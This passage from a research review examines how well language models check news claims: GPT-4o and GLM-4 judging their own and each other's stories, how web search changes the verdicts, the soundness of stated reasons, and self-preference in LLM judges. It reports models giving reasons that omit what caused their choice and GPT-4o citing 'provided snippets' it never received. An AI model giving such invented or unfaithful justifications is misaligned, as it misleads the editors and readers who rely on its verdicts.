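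Niwa and colleagues also varied what the model saw besides the claim. Stating the date, as the Brandeis prompts did, changed the scores that GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 reached from memory by less than 0.01. Adding the original question and the whole answer also made little difference to these two models, but four smaller open models did much worse with this context than when they judged the claim on its own. Their scores without evidence fell from 0.44–0.49 to 0.26–0.33, about as low as guessing. With the added context, they labeled nearly everything as supported, apparently because they took the surrounding answer as a sign that the claim was true.

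Models score much lower when they have to grade claims on a finer scale. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to reproduce the six ratings used by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without search, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.26, against about 0.16 for guessing. The best result was 0.38, from the reasoning model o1. Where reasoning models beat comparable standard ones, the average gain was only 0.06, and one of the four did slightly worse, which makes sense if the models lack knowledge. These scores are a poor guide to how well models give plain true-or-false verdicts, since calling a "Mostly False" claim "False" counts as entirely wrong. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which the much older GPT-3 reached nearly 70% on PolitiFact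 claims with only two labels.

Memory helps even newer models very little with recent news. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), models without internet access answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of questions about fresh news correctly, and some correct answers came from reasoning about what was likely. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports a similar 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna on facts that had changed after its cutoff. Answering an open question is harder than judging a claim, but a model that doesn't know the new fact has little to judge the claim by.

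Models differ in how they respond to claims they can't verify. GPT-4o often declined to give a verdict. So did the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 47% of 500 real-world claims in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025). Other models tend to label unfamiliar material false, as Zhang and Stadie found with genuine news passages.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this tendency using references to scientific papers, instead of news, from before and after the cutoff. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 as made up, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. It could have answered "uncertain" but hardly ever did on the older papers. Two models with later cutoffs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, flagged only 12% and 7% of the more recent papers, possibly because they had seen some of them in training.

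When Kim and colleagues stated the models' training cutoff in the prompt, false alarms on recent papers fell, mostly because the models abstained instead. The instructions can therefore affect whether a model that lacks the relevant information raises a false alarm or abstains. GPT-4o's low rate of false alarms on the Brandeis claims may be due as much to its tendency to abstain as to its knowledge, and a newer model that answers every question could have more knowledge and still raise more false alarms.

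## The Brandeis experiment: reasons given and the effect of web search

An editor has to know what is wrong with a story to correct it, so a model's reason can matter as much as its verdict. Yao and colleagues graded both the reasons and the verdicts, for whole articles and for single claims. They also tested whether web search results helped GPT-4o judge the claims from its own stories.

### Scoring the reasons

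The researchers sorted every reply into one of five categories: a correct verdict with no reason, a correct verdict with a correct reason, a correct verdict with a wrong reason, a wrong verdict, or no assessment. They did not grade the reasons given for wrong verdicts.

Most replies with a verdict included a reason, although the published prompts call only for a verdict and a concise answer. In one example graded as correct, the claim was that Kamala Harris was president of the United States in 2024. The model replied that she was vice president and Joe Biden was president, which is enough information for an editor to correct the story.

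The table shows how often the reason was wrong when the verdict was correct and came with a reason:

| Judge and text | Articles | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o on its own text | 5 of 35 (14%) | 5 of 311 (2%) |
| GPT-4o on GLM-4's text | 5 of 36 (14%) | 42 of 391 (11%) |
| GLM-4 on its own text | 2 of 33 (6%) | 24 of 336 (7%) |
| GLM-4 on GPT-4o's text | 1 of 38 (3%) | 13 of 284 (5%) |

When GPT-4o judged its own text, it gave wrong reasons far more often for articles than for claims. This pattern doesn't appear in the other three rows. On GLM-4's text the gap is small, and GLM-4's own reasons were slightly worse for claims. The article figures are also imprecise, since 5 of 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 29%.

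Part of the gap arises because the claims included true ones and the articles did not. It is hard for a model to go wrong when explaining why a true claim is true. All five of GPT-4o's wrong reasons on its own claims were about false claims, as were 40 of its 42 on GLM-4's claims. Among correct verdicts on false claims, including those without a reason, GPT-4o gave a wrong reason for 5 of 206 on its own text (2%) and 40 of 312 on GLM-4's (13%). The 13% is practically the same as the rate for whole articles.

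It is unclear why GPT-4o did so much worse on GLM-4's claims. Most of the 42 cases might come from a few stories, because a model that gets an event wrong can give the same wrong reason for every claim about it.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

In one of the stories, Naomi Osaka beats Iga Świątek in the final of the 2024 Australian Open. A claim from it quotes Osaka's post-match interview. The claim is false because the real final was between Sabalenka and Zheng. The model called it incorrect on the grounds that the tournament takes place in January and the date was July 29, so Osaka would not be talking about a recent victory.

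Both facts are correct but irrelevant to the claim, which does not describe the interview as recent. The same argument would apply equally to a genuine interview that Sabalenka gave after winning in January. An editor who relied on it might add the month to the story but still name Osaka as champion.

The opposite happened when GPT-4o used search results to judge the true claim that Sabalenka was the tournament's second seed. Its reply first called the claim false, then quoted a result that described Sabalenka as "No. 2-ranked", explained that ranking and seeding usually match, and concluded that the claim was accurate. Yao and colleagues list this as a failure of reasoning, but the reasoning is fine and the mistake is in the opening verdict. None of the five categories covers a wrong verdict with a good reason, and the reply would count as correct if the graders took its last sentence as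 the verdict.

### What a correct reason has to mention

A claim usually contains one error, so a correct reason has to identify that error. But GPT-4o's articles had about 11 false claims each, and Yao and colleagues do not explain how many of them a reason had to mention to count as correct.

Under the most lenient rule, an explanation counts as correct if it identifies any real error. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) used this rule for summaries that contradicted their source documents. Annotators marked an explanation as entirely correct if it identified and explained at least one inconsistency. Under this rule, a model that missed a story's planted error could still get full credit for naming a different one. A stricter rule would require the planted error, and the strictest would require all the errors, which would be hard to list in a concise answer.

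If Yao and colleagues used the lenient rule, the 14% is rather high, because GPT-4o had about 11 chances per story to name a real error. If they accepted only the planted error, some of the five "wrong" reasons may have been other real errors.

The lenient rule is enough for deciding whether to reject an article but not for repairing one, because an editor who corrects only the error named in the reply could still publish the other ten.

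### Reasons written after the verdict

A reason can be correct without being what led the model to its verdict. If GPT-4o's answer opens with "The claim is false", the explanation that follows cannot have influenced that verdict. Both may draw on the same knowledge, but the model may instead have rejected the claim because it sounded unlikely and then produced a fact to justify the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) shows that the reasons a language model gives for a choice can omit what actually caused it. In its experiments, models chose between two responses that carried labels, such as whether an expert or an unknown source had written them. Swapping these two labels changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first response by 18 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned the labels in their written reasons. Everything they wrote about the responses may have been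 accurate, so a grader who checked only for accuracy would have missed the labels' effect.

Testing corrected versions of the stories could also show whether a stated reason affects a verdict. If GPT-4o gives the date as its reason for rejecting the Sabalenka story but also rejects the corrected version, the date probably wasn't what led it to reject the original. Yao and colleagues did not include corrected versions in the article test, so their grades show how often the stated reasons were correct but not how often those reasons led to the verdicts.

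### How explanations affect people

Wrong reasons would do little harm if readers noticed them. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o's explanations influence people who label news. They asked 124 people to classify short news texts as left, center or right, first alone and then after seeing GPT-4o's label with an explanation. The explanation was one sentence for half the participants and three points for the other half. The reference label for each text was the political leaning the website AllSides assigns to its publisher.

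After participants saw GPT-4o's answer, their confidence rose by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale when its label matched the reference and by 0.45 when it did not. They changed their label in 20% of cases with the longer explanation and 8% with the short one. Among those who had initially disagreed with GPT-4o, 42% adopted its label after the longer explanation and 15% after the short one.

Political leaning is partly a matter of opinion, so these people were not necessarily wrong to change their minds. Wang and colleagues always showed the label and explanation together, and the two groups saw different labels for 8 of the 60 texts. The comparison suggests that longer explanations persuade more, but it can't measure the effect of the label alone.

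Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used questions with definite answers. Participants judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve, which resembles the position of a reader who can't check a news claim. Half the answers were wrong. The shares below follow from the published accuracy figures:

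| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable to such explanations, since an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Only 25 people saw each version, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

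People can be persuaded even on questions they can judge for themselves. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that people found answers to common-sense questions more plausible after reading a language model's argument for them, and less plausible after reading one against them.

Showing people the evidence may be safer than showing them a model's explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages retrieved from a document with explanations written by a model, as aids for people checking AI answers against that document. Both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. For news, DeVerna and colleagues cite experimental evidence that inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can make people worse at judging headlines.

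### Adding web search

Yao and colleagues tested search only on the 697 claims from GPT-4o's own stories, with GPT-4o as the judge. They entered each claim into Google and added up to five results to the prompt, mostly as short snippets rather than full pages. They did not try this with whole articles because of the cost and the limit on query length, so the test can't show whether search would help more with articles or with claims.

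Search changed the verdicts on true and false claims in different ways:

| | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, reason correct or absent | 143 (87%) | 111 (67%) | 201 (38%) | 371 (70%) |
| Correct, wrong reason | 0 | 1 (0.6%) | 5 (0.9%) | 10 (1.9%) |
| Wrong | 4 (2.4%) | 24 (14.5%) | 29 (5.5%) | 68 (12.8%) |
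| No assessment | 18 (11%) | 29 (18%) | 297 (56%) | 83 (16%) |

Overall, web search reduced the share of claims GPT-4o left undecided from 45% to 16%, a drop of 203 claims. Correct verdicts rose from 50% to 71% of all claims, but wrong verdicts also rose, from 5% to 13%, an increase of 59. Of the claims it decided, GPT-4o got 91% right without search and 84% with it.

Search improved GPT-4o's verdicts only on false claims. On true claims, GPT-4o gave fewer correct verdicts, raised six times as many false alarms and declined to give a verdict more often. It had judged many of these claims correctly without search, but the search prompt required verdicts based on the snippets, and a snippet of a sentence or two may omit a fact that the full page includes.

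Search also made GPT-4o's "true" verdicts much less reliable. With search, only 62% of the claims it labeled true were true, compared with 83% without. A newsroom that printed every claim GPT-4o labeled true would have printed 68 false claims with search and 29 without. "False" verdicts remained fairly reliable, at 94% correct with search and 98% without.

Whether search helps overall again depends on the share of claims that are true. At the same success rates, search would produce more correct verdicts only if that share were below about 64%, and in ordinary news it is presumably much higher.

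For the earlier example of a story with 20 claims, two of them false, the Brandeis rates imply these average results:

| | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims caught | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| False claims accepted | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| True claims rejected | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Claims left undecided | 3.1 | 3.5 |

With search, GPT-4o would catch more of the errors, but about two-thirds of its "false" verdicts would be false alarms. It would not leave fewer claims undecided, because the reduction in the experiment came from false claims. An editor with time to check every flagged claim might still prefer search, but an automatic filter that used it would reject a lot of accurate reporting. The search-equipped checker that Wilde and colleagues built suggests that more recent models may have a similar weakness.

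### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts that GPT-4o gave with web search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. Irrelevant or missing results were therefore the main problem in about 70% of the errors, although GPT-4o could have declined to judge in those cases.

The paper's examples show that search results can mislead even when they seem relevant. One claim was that the pianist Bruce Liu played Chopin's first piano concerto in the final of the International Chopin Piano Competition on October 25, 2021. GPT-4o rejected it because a snippet listed Liu with the second concerto. Liu did play the first concerto in the final, so the snippet presumably described another performance. "False" is arguably still the right verdict, because the competition was over by October 25. But an editor who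 followed GPT-4o's explanation would have replaced the correct concerto and kept the wrong date.

Another claim began "The first shark attack took place on Sunday, June 30, 2024" and placed the attack at a beach in Maine. In the full story, this was the first of three supposed attacks that summer. GPT-4o took "first" to mean the first ever and rejected the claim because a shark had killed a swimmer in Maine years earlier. The researchers had rewritten the claim by hand so that it could stand alone, but it still lacked the context that explained "first".

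The search returned nothing for 114 of the 697 claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and got 64 right (86%), slightly better than its 84% on the claims with results. A search for an event that never happened will often find nothing, so most of the 114 claims were probably false, and a model could do well without skill by guessing "false" each time. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty results prompted such guesses. Guessing this way would mislabel a real but unreported local event as false.

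The explanations for these verdicts could be entirely made up. One claim attributed a statement about a university project to the town manager of Watertown. Without search results, GPT-4o replied that the president of the town council had made it instead. GPT-4o had presumably invented the quotation when it wrote the story, in which case nobody had said it.

Another claim was that the basketball player Russell Westbrook had congratulated "PG" on an amazing career. GPT-4o replied that "the provided snippets" showed Paul George announcing his retirement, though it had received no snippets and George had not retired. It first called the claim false, then endorsed its main part in the last sentence of the reply.

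Such cases are more dangerous than an ordinary wrong reason because they seem to cite evidence. When the search found nothing, 6 of the 64 correct verdicts (9%) came with wrong reasons, compared with 5 of 429 (1%) when it returned results. One safeguard would be to return "no assessment" whenever a search finds nothing. On these 114 claims, this would have prevented 10 wrong verdicts but also 64 correct ones, some of which were not supported by good reasons.

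### A change in the instructions

When Yao and colleagues added search, they also changed the prompt. In the published search version, they dropped the date and the request for a concise answer, told the model to base its verdict on the search snippets, and asked for "a clear and reasoned explanation". These changes could affect the verdicts even if the search results were useless.

Asking a model for a reasoned evaluation may make it less likely to decline. GPT-4o had no more evidence than before for the 114 claims without search results, yet it left only 35% of them undecided, compared with 45% of all claims under the original prompt. This comparison is rough because Yao and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o declined on the same 114 claims under the original prompt. If these claims were harder than average, as seems likely, the wording could have had a larger effect than the ten-point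 difference suggests.

The experiment shows what happened when the researchers switched to a different procedure that included search, so the effect of the search results themselves remains uncertain. Running both prompts on the same claims, with and without the search results, would have separated that effect from the effect of the prompt.

Bakke and Heggelund found a similar drop in undecided claims. Llama 3.1 8B left 47% of the claims undecided when it worked from memory, but a full fact-checking system built on it, with retrieved documents, left only 2.4% undecided. "Refuted" verdicts accounted for most of the change, rising from 27% of the claims to 67%. Here too, the procedure changed along with the evidence, and earlier versions of the system were known to be poor at recognizing when evidence was lacking.

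### When the evidence contains the answer

DeVerna and colleagues asked models to reproduce PolitiFact's six ratings and found that search greatly improved the results of only some models. GPT-4o's average F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.76, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.23 to 0.57. Two Gemini models did slightly worse with search than without, at 0.27 and 0.25. They almost never cited a web page, which suggests that they made little use of search.

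GPT-4o gained so much because it could often read PolitiFact's rating of the claim it was judging. In 46% of its answers, it linked to the PolitiFact article about that claim. Looking up a fact-check is a sensible way to check an old political claim, but it can't work for a story that a model has just invented, because no fact-checker has written about it yet.

DeVerna and colleagues also built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the summaries most similar to each claim. With six summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90 and most of the other models scored above 0.8. Reasoning models no longer had a real advantage. The reasoning model o1 scored 0.91, compared with 0.38 from memory. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information rather than the ability to reason about it.

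The test supports the point about access better than the one about reasoning. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the six summaries included the right one for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. To test whether a model can weigh evidence, the researchers would have had to remove the verdicts.

The rare cases where the right summary was missing are closer to the situation with new stories. In these cases the models often gave a rating even though the prompt told them to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. They also sometimes used that label when the right summary was there. Some of the ratings given without the right summary may have been justified, since a model could know the answer or find it in a related summary. Still, giving them resembles GPT-4o's behavior with empty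 search results.

### Claims that no source settles

Better search doesn't help when there is no evidence to find. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) measured how often this happens with text that a model writes from memory. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, then extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. It labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the page.

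The further the subjects were from the starting point, the more claims remained open:

| Links from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 6 | 56% | 1% | 43% |

The first row comes from only ten articles, but the trend continues steadily through the larger samples. The table also leaves out subjects without a Wikipedia page, which made up about half of the subjects six links away.

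Saeed and Razniewski interpret this to mean that GPT-5-mini does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the sources simply don't cover the true claims it makes. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), their companion paper about the project's website, describes the model's main failure as "silence, not error". But it also acknowledges that unverifiable claims could be either true or plausible inventions, and the data can't rule out invention. As with the party in Watertown, few sources are likely to contradict a made-up detail about a little-known person. Even if every label in the table is right, the share of true claims six links away could be anywhere from 56% to 99%.

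Some claims that are unverifiable on Wikipedia can be settled with other sources. Six of the ten claims in an article about a linguistics conference were unverifiable on Wikipedia, but a search of selected websites supported five of them. However, when Saeed and Razniewski checked a random sample of articles against those websites instead of Wikipedia, 43% of the claims were unverifiable.

Their searches used only the subject's name, so that the text of an article could not influence which evidence the checker saw. Yao and colleagues searched for the full wording of each claim, including any false details. Searching this way is more specific, but it could favor pages that contain the same error, or find nothing because no page matches it.

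## Whether models are lenient towards their own text

GPT-4o accepted false articles and false claims that it had written, but a judge that lacked the relevant facts might have accepted them from any writer. GPT-4o was lenient towards its own text only if it accepted errors there that it would have caught in comparable text by another model. Testing this requires at least two models that each judge both their own text and the other's, as GPT-4o and GLM-4 did with news stories in the Brandeis experiment.

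### Articles by two writers

Yao and colleagues report these misses among the articles, all of which were false:

| Judge | GPT-4o's 47 articles | GLM-4's 45 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9 (19%) | 2 (4%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8 (17%) | 2 (4%) |
| GLM-4 | 8 (17%) | 10 (22%) |

GPT-4o and GLM-4 each accepted a larger share of their own articles than of the other's, and the gap is wide for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that GPT-4o writes more convincing false stories. The planted errors probably don't make its stories more convincing, since both sets contain nearly the same mix (30 and 28 stories with a false event, for example, and 17 each with a wrong place), but the details GPT-4o added around the errors could. If GPT-4o's stories were more convincing, every judge would miss more of them than of GLM-4's. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo did, but GLM-4 missed more of its own.

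The crossed design makes it possible to remove the difficulty of the articles from the average:

average leniency towards own articles = ½ × [(19.1 − 4.4) + (22.2 − 17.0)] ≈ 10 percentage points

The first difference is for GPT-4o and the second is for GLM-4. If GPT-4o's articles are harder for everyone, the first difference grows and the second shrinks by the same amount, so their average doesn't change. A judge that accepts a lot from all writers raises both numbers in its pair, so their difference stays the same. But with so few articles, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about zero to 20 points.

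The design can't show how the 10 points divide between the two models. That depends on how much harder GPT-4o's articles are to judge, which only a neutral judge could measure. GPT-4-turbo wrote none of the stories, and its miss rate was 13 points higher on GPT-4o's articles than on GLM-4's. If it is neutral, GPT-4o's leniency is only about 2 points and GLM-4's is about 18. But GPT-4-turbo comes from the same company as GPT-4o and may share its weaknesses, so the 13-point gap could itself be leniency towards a related model. A third judge from an unrelated company would have helped.

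GPT-4o caught 82% of GLM-4's articles and 77% of its own. This gap is much smaller than the one in misses because GPT-4o left six of GLM-4's articles undecided and only two of its own.

### The same comparison for claims

Yao and colleagues observe that both models gave more wrong verdicts on claims from their own stories. The table gives the results at temperature 0. The last three columns cover only the false claims, since those are the ones a lenient judge would accept:

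| Judge and text | Wrong, of all claims answered | False claims caught | False claims accepted | False claims undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o on its own | 8.6% | 39% | 29 (5.5%) | 56% |
| GPT-4o on GLM-4's | 2.2% | 58% | 8 (1.5%) | 40% |
| GLM-4 on its own | 4.2% | 47% | 10 (1.9%) | 51% |
| GLM-4 on GPT-4o's | 4.0% | 28% | 8 (1.5%) | 70% |

For GLM-4 the difference is negligible, and five of its 15 wrong verdicts on its own claims were false alarms, the opposite of leniency. When GLM-4 gave five answers per claim and the majority decided the verdict, it was wrong on 8.0% of its own claims and 4.6% of GPT-4o's, counting only the claims it answered. Yao and colleagues do not split those errors into misses and false alarms.

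The share of false claims caught gives little evidence that either model is lenient towards its own text. GPT-4o and GLM-4 each caught 19 percentage points more of GLM-4's false claims than of GPT-4o's. GLM-4's false claims were apparently easier to reject, and whether a model was judging its own claims made no measurable difference.

Authorship may still have affected how a judge treated the false claims it failed to catch. Of these, GPT-4o accepted 9% of those from its own stories and 4% of those from GLM-4's, and left the rest undecided. However, the 29 accepted claims could come from only a few stories.

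### Larger tests on other tasks

Later studies have compared models' verdicts on their own and others' work with far more data, although none of their tasks is checking news.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and general knowledge. One model solved a problem, and the same or another model reasoned about the solution and called it correct or incorrect. Judges accepted wrong solutions more readily when they had written them, or when a model from the same family had. (A family here means models of different sizes from one series, such as Llama 3.)

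They also calculated what such a judge is worth to someone who keeps asking for solutions until the judge accepts one:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

The gain from using a judge is the accuracy of the solutions it accepts minus the accuracy of all the model's solutions. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions its judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from judging themselves, and they accepted more of their own wrong solutions.

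Difficulty could also explain part of this. A strong model mostly fails on hard problems, so its own wrong solutions are hard to judge, while weaker models also give it many wrong solutions to easy problems. Some models also check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. The model has already missed the errors left in such a solution once, so it is unlikely to find many of them in a second check.

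Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, estimated how much of the apparent bias comes from difficulty. They reproduced earlier experiments in which a judge chose between its own answer and a better one by another model. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. If the judge chooses the substitute as often as it chose its own answer, authorship made no difference. Over 37,448 comparisons, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the measured preference.

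Models still preferred their own text on some tasks. On questions designed to test truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, 9.1 points more than it gave the substitutes. On summaries of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favored the substitutes by 18 to 23 points. The summary task is the closest of the tests to news, but the judges were choosing the better summary, not deciding whether a report was true.

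### One's own errors or one's own answers in general

A judge might accept its own errors because it tends to accept its own answers, right or wrong. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this general tendency from leniency towards errors in particular. They tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 verdicts.

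In the Brandeis grid, the same six models were both writers and judges, so the statistical analysis could separate each judge's leniency towards its own text from how permissive it was overall and how convincing the errors were. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. If a judge would accept an error from other models half the time, it would accept the same error from itself about 70% to 90% of the time.

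Jin and colleagues then took 1,200 answers, half of them right, and had all six models judge them. On average, the models accepted their own answers more often whether these were right or wrong:

| | Extra acceptance of own answers |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 17.6 points |
| Right answers | 10.5 points |
| Difference | 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) |

More than half of the leniency towards errors therefore also appears with right answers. Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference can't explain all of the leniency. The remaining 7.1 points depend heavily on one model, Gemma-4, whose difference was 26 points. The other five models average about 3 points, and no model's difference was statistically significant after correction for testing six models.

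Models' preference for their own right answers is not necessarily a bias either. A model that answers a question correctly will usually recognize that answer as correct afterwards, but it may have got the question wrong when another model got it right. Consistency alone would therefore make models accept their own answers more often in both rows of the table.

### When the error is plain to see

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) uses errors that a program can confirm. Four mid-tier models wrote texts under instructions such as writing only in capital letters. When a draft broke an instruction, the researchers produced an edit and used the program to confirm that it fixed the error. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from another family also accepted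 or rejected the edit, but saw only the task, the draft and the edit.

Over 85 drafts, the author models rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that models defend their own drafts. But while the author models in all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, the outside models' rate ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. Strict outside models make the author models look more open to correction by comparison, so the average could hide some defensiveness. Having every other model judge each draft, as Jin and colleagues did with their images, would have fixed this. Guey and Bougault also note that they did not test factual corrections.

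### Shared gaps in knowledge

A model that has learned a wrong date for the Australian Open final will probably accept that date in any article, whether it or another writer wrote it. The model seems lenient towards its own text only because that text contains the errors it can't detect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this effect in models that grade other models' answers. The graders marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the grader. Overlapping knowledge could also explain why GPT-4-turbo's misses are so similar to GPT-4o's.

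Jin and colleagues found direct evidence of such gaps. They took 1,503 wrong answers and put each question again to the model that had got it wrong, without showing it the earlier answer. The model made the same or a compatible error in 76% of cases and answered correctly in only 8%. A judge that repeats its errors in this way can accept its own mistakes without favoring its own text.

Guey and Bougault's results also fit this explanation. They detected no leniency. Seeing that a text is not all in capitals takes no outside knowledge, so gaps in knowledge can't keep a model from noticing the error. Checking news, by contrast, depends heavily on outside knowledge. Lu and colleagues found that judging added least on tasks that rely on recalled facts, because checking an answer then takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

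But shared gaps in knowledge don't easily explain the Brandeis articles. The planted errors came from the researchers' prompts, and both models appear to have received nearly the same prompts. A judge that doesn't know when the final took place should miss the wrong date in both models' stories. If knowledge gaps made GPT-4o accept more of its own articles, they must have concerned the details it added itself. GLM-4 might have added details that GPT-4o knew to be wrong.

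Models also miss some errors that they have the knowledge to catch. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 21.9% of its own made-up facts when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step first. Reasoning adds no facts, so the model must have failed to use some that it had when it answered directly, unless reasoning just made it more likely to reject any claim, true or false. The Brandeis prompts asked for concise answers, which may have limited GPT-4o in the same way. The GPT-3.5 Turbo test did not include text by other models, so it does not measure whether the model was lenient towards its own.

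### Familiar wording

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to wording like its own. If a judge takes smooth, expected wording as a sign of quality or truth, it will favor its own text without recognizing it, and will also favor text by similar models. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. But similar solutions tend to share mistakes as well as wording, so the result could be explained equally well by judges missing mistakes they would make themselves.

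Changing the wording while keeping the answer separates the two explanations better. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing two words with synonyms made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Since the answer stayed the same, shared gaps can't explain the drop. The replacement made the judges worse at recognizing their own text too, so the result doesn't show whether familiarity or recognition was responsible. An awkward synonym could also make an answer look worse regardless of who wrote it.

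In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, so that differences in the models' own wording could not affect the ratings. The models then rated the choices on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Most rated their own choices higher. The researchers excluded two models because at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion fell on two adjacent scores. After they also adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, the average preference for a model's own choices was practically zero.

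If familiar wording matters, the Brandeis models should have been more lenient towards their own articles than towards claims from those articles, because people had extracted and rewritten the claims by hand. Average leniency in misses is consistent with this, at about 10 points for articles and only about 2 points for false claims. This is weak support, since the judges left so many claims undecided that they had few chances to miss a false one.

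### Recognising one's own text

A model might also favor a text because it recognizes the text as its own. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each generated 100 short texts, and every model then classified all 1,000 texts as its own or not. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% accuracy on these texts and 72% on a second set of longer ones.

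The models did no better at picking the author from a list of all ten models. They were right about one time in ten, the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 98% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Some models linked good writing to these well-known names in their written reasoning. Bai and colleagues argue that a model can't favor a text for being its own if it can't recognize the text as its own, so familiar style is a more plausible cause of the preference.

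This argument depends on how one tests recognition. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that models recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they saw one at a time, as the Brandeis models did. Models also tended to claim whichever text they thought was better as their own. They recognized their own text well against weaker writers but did worse than chance against stronger ones. When the researchers adjusted the scores to reflect a comparison with an equally strong writer, most models still scored somewhat above chance, so some recognition seems to be real.

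St. Amand and colleagues also trained three small models to recognize their own text. After training, the models chose their own text as the better of two more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. This suggests that recognizing their own text can cause models to prefer it. But the recognition and preference questions used nearly the same prompt, so the training may have taught the models to pick their own text whichever question they were asked.

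Newer models can recognize far more. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The finding that models can't recognize their own text therefore no longer holds for the strongest models, and neither does the argument Bai and colleagues based on it. It is still unknown whether such models use this ability when asked only whether a story is true.

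A model doesn't need to recognize its own text if the prompt says who wrote it. Chae and colleagues told their judges that a choice was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. The judges rated choices about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale with the first label than with the second, regardless of who had actually made the choice. All ten models showed this effect.

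Labels had no such effect in a small pilot by Guey and Bougault. Two models accepted 44.3% of good edits to a draft described as their own and 43.5% when the same draft was described as another model's. The tasks differ, since which ingredients make a better story is a matter of opinion, while a missing capital letter is plain to see. A reporter who asks a chatbot to check a story in the same conversation where the chatbot wrote it also reveals who wrote it. Whether that matters may depend on the claim, because a model that can't tell when a match took place has little more than an impression to go on. Opening a new conversation removes this cue but doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

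## Genuine news articles judged to be fake

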